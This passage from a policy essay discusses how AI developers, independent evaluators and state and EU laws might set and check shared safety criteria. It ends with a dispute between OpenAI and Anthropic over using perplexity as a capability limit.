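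By September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were working on Hassabis's idea, without the federal oversight. OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Six days later, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* proposed a way to make national and international standards fit together, with common measurements and rules for reporting incidents. It also argued that the United States should lead. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* later reported that the three companies hoped to launch their body by early 2027.

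Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a body provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They modeled it on FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms on the industry's behalf (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support in the Trump administration. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised the president against a standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*).

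Many of the details come from 李 (Li)'s *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of The Information's story. The authority would support outside testing before a model's release, write rules for reporting incidents, explain how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments, and accredit auditors. The working group hadn't decided whether the authority should test models itself or how to divide the work with CAISI, which some members thought lacked the resources for increasingly complex tests.

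The plan covers several of the eight tasks. A body that accredits auditors can require them all to apply a rubric the same way, and one backed by the leading developers could probably change a criterion in weeks. But it would set criteria for its founders' own products. FINRA is in a similar position, but the US Securities and Exchange Commission oversees it, and a brokerage firm generally can't deal with the public unless it is a member. The companies haven't said what their authority could do to a member that broke the rules or left.

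### Outside evaluators with inside access

Independent evaluators could check how companies apply shared criteria, whoever writes them. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving METR employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators need expertise in how tests of frontier models go wrong. They also need independence, which includes holding no equity in the company. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced similar arrangements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Its protocols cover disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

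The first results show that an evaluator may be able to share little of what it learns. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) studied how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk and say where Anthropic had removed information. But to avoid helping competitors, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers would therefore find it hard to check whether another evaluator had applied the same standard to OpenAI.

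Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and employs people whose social ties to AI companies would disqualify a financial auditor. METR itself disclosed these ties and said that it shares a building with some AI company staff. Such ties are hard to avoid in a small field, and disclosing them helps. The objection about revocable access is harder to answer, because an evaluator that may lose access after a harsh report has a reason to write a mild one. A law or an industry contract could fix that by taking the decision about access away from the company.

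Access alone doesn't make results comparable. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI platform Hugging Face, considers evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests important alongside access. If METR examines one company and Transluce another, each with its own methods, a buyer has the same problem as the pharmacy chain and can't readily compare the results. But checking a shared rubric requires much less access. An evaluator can draw a random sample of transcripts and rerun the judge without seeing a company's research plans, so there is less to redact.

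None of these candidates is suited to all eight tasks, so dividing the tasks seems more promising. A body in which deployers and users vote would define the harms, institutes would hold the hidden items and maintain the judge, and evaluators would check how organizations apply the rubric. This would also separate the people who write criteria from those who earn money by testing against them. Its weakness is coordination, since a disputed score could involve all three groups.

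### Capture by the largest developers

Large developers could use a standards body to get lenient criteria. They would know how their models perform on every proposal, so they could oppose the ones that make them look bad and give respectable technical reasons. They could also support requirements so expensive that only they can meet them. According to Li, some people in the industry worry about this, particularly for developers of open models, who may struggle to take part in writing the standards. The plan initially leaves Meta and many open-model developers out of the evaluations, but its standards could apply to them later.

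Large developers have tested more frontier models than anyone else, and criteria that ignore how judges and models behave will fail in practice. This partly supports the usual argument that these developers should set the criteria because they know the most. But knowing how to detect a harm doesn't make someone the right person to decide whether it counts. Medical researchers separated these questions by letting patients help choose the outcomes and leaving much of the choice of instruments to specialists.

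Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) responds to an offer from AI executives to the G7 heads of government. It recommends accepting a shared framework for standards, provided that governments and civil society help write the standards and that the standards are enforceable. A seat on the standards body alone may not be enough, because a patient group with one vote and no technical staff can't easily challenge a developer's claim that a criterion is unworkable. The body could pay for such groups to get their own advice, and publish votes with the reasons for them. It could also require anyone who calls a criterion unworkable to release the transcripts on which the criterion fails.

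Putting governments in charge also carries risks. A federal plan can easily stall, as the draft executive order did, and the companies that lobby standards bodies also lobby governments.

### Room for small deployers

Small deployers are more likely to miss the meetings where shared criteria are set than to be outvoted in them. Running a shared test like VERA-MH takes them little effort, but attending meetings takes much more. A working group that meets for two hours a week takes up about 100 hours a year, not counting the time spent reading documents. A clinic with one IT manager can't assign someone to this full time, as a large developer can.

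One remedy is to let small deployers vote remotely through a Delphi study. For example, three hundred clinics could each spend half an hour rating proposed criteria, and the organizers could count their votes separately. Associations of pharmacies or community banks could also each send one well-briefed delegate to represent all their members.

Small deployers also need a version of the criteria they can afford to use. A pharmacy that buys a chatbot could get results for the core criteria from the vendor and run only its local criteria itself. That works only if the vendor tested the same system, because the pharmacy's instructions and documents can change how the underlying model behaves. A short retest on a sample of the core items would catch the worst problems. According to AISI, France's AI institute similarly advises evaluators with few resources to start with the decision that the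 results will inform, then use light tests to find out whether deeper ones are worthwhile.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the law's approach as letting companies design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check the companies' claims. These developers must also describe how they take account of national and international standards and industry best practices. This could give shared safety criteria some legal weight, but a company can describe its approach to a standard without adopting it.

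New York and Illinois have followed California. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). It will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. California allows 15 days for most incident reports. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

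Whether audits make companies' results comparable depends on what the auditor checks. Suppose one company's framework classifies a model as dangerous if it gives useful help on 10% of hazardous requests, and another's sets the limit at 30%. An auditor could find that both companies followed their frameworks, and readers could not tell from the audits that one company's limit is three times the other's. If auditors also had to report results on a few common criteria, the same audits would produce comparable numbers at little extra cost.

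The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security applies to the most capable models. As the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes, an appendix to that chapter requires evaluations to have internal validity (flaws in the test don't explain the result), external validity (the result carries over to real conditions) and reproducibility (someone who repeats the procedure gets the same result). Two companies could meet all three requirements with different definitions of harm, and a regulator then couldn't compare their scores.

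These laws require disclosure, and Illinois also requires an audit, but they don't prescribe a common rubric. They apply to companies that develop powerful models. The pharmacy chain only uses one, so the laws don't cover its chatbot tests.

Lehane (2026) says in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI wants Congress to pass mandatory national safety requirements based on capability. Congress would then probably have to agree on common measurements, because a legal threshold means little if every company measures it differently. Until then, buyers can help enforce shared criteria. A large hospital group, for example, could refuse to consider any chatbot without results on the core criteria. It has leverage over a vendor that wants its contract, much as regulators had over the companies that ran arthritis trials.

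### The dispute over perplexity

A recent argument between OpenAI and Anthropic, about capability rather than safety, shows how hard it is to agree on a measure even without rubrics or judges. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The suggested measure is perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed eight days earlier.

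Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training, known as pretraining. The model reads a text one token at a time and gives a probability for each possible next token. If $p_i$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then over $N$ tokens

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i \qquad\qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{\text{loss}}$$

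A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and that models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. By the formula above, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would adopt common limits and not cross one until their ability to monitor AI behavior reached a particular milestone.

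Loss has an advantage over any safety rubric as a measure because it is calculated from a formula, with no criteria to interpret and no judge to calibrate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Pachocki's hope that loss will serve as a metric for comparing developers.

At present it can't do that, because each company measures loss on its own private code. The companies apply the same formula to different tests, like the hospital and the bank with their different requests. Even a common text wouldn't be quite enough, because models can split the same text into different numbers of tokens. Suppose two models predict the same 12,000-byte file equally well, with a total loss of 2,700. If one splits the file into 3,000 tokens and the other into 4,000, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.675. The companies would have to report loss per byte, which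 is 0.225 for both. Someone would also have to keep the common text out of training data, which is the same job as holding hidden items.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) was Anthropic's reply, published on December 4. It included Anthropic's loss curve and an offer to collaborate, but argued that loss misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that using it as the measure would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. This later stage of training rewards a model for good outputs, and loss doesn't measure its effects. GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but according to The Rupture Brief they score 127 and 142.5 on the capability index that Kaplan used.

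Separate evidence supports Kaplan on this point. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates that open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity still improve about half as fast as the best open-weight models overall (confidence interval 35 to 75%). If that holds for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure the estimate applies to them, especially once a cap gives them a reason to put more effort into the later stages.

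Kaplan calls loss an "excellent research tool" for things like forecasting how strong a model will be, but objects to using it as the basis for a limit. A shared safety score could run into the same problem once a release depends on it. The body that maintains a measure should therefore say which decisions the measure supports, and retest it before anyone uses it for a new decision.

The dispute also shows that companies can disclose figures before they agree on shared criteria. Both companies published figures that they had kept private, although OpenAI expected its own to help competitors. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had already proposed tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies allocate their computing power. The first of these would need as careful a definition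 as any breach of confidentiality, because somebody would have to decide, for example, whether to credit the model or the engineer when the engineer accepts the model's code after changing two lines.
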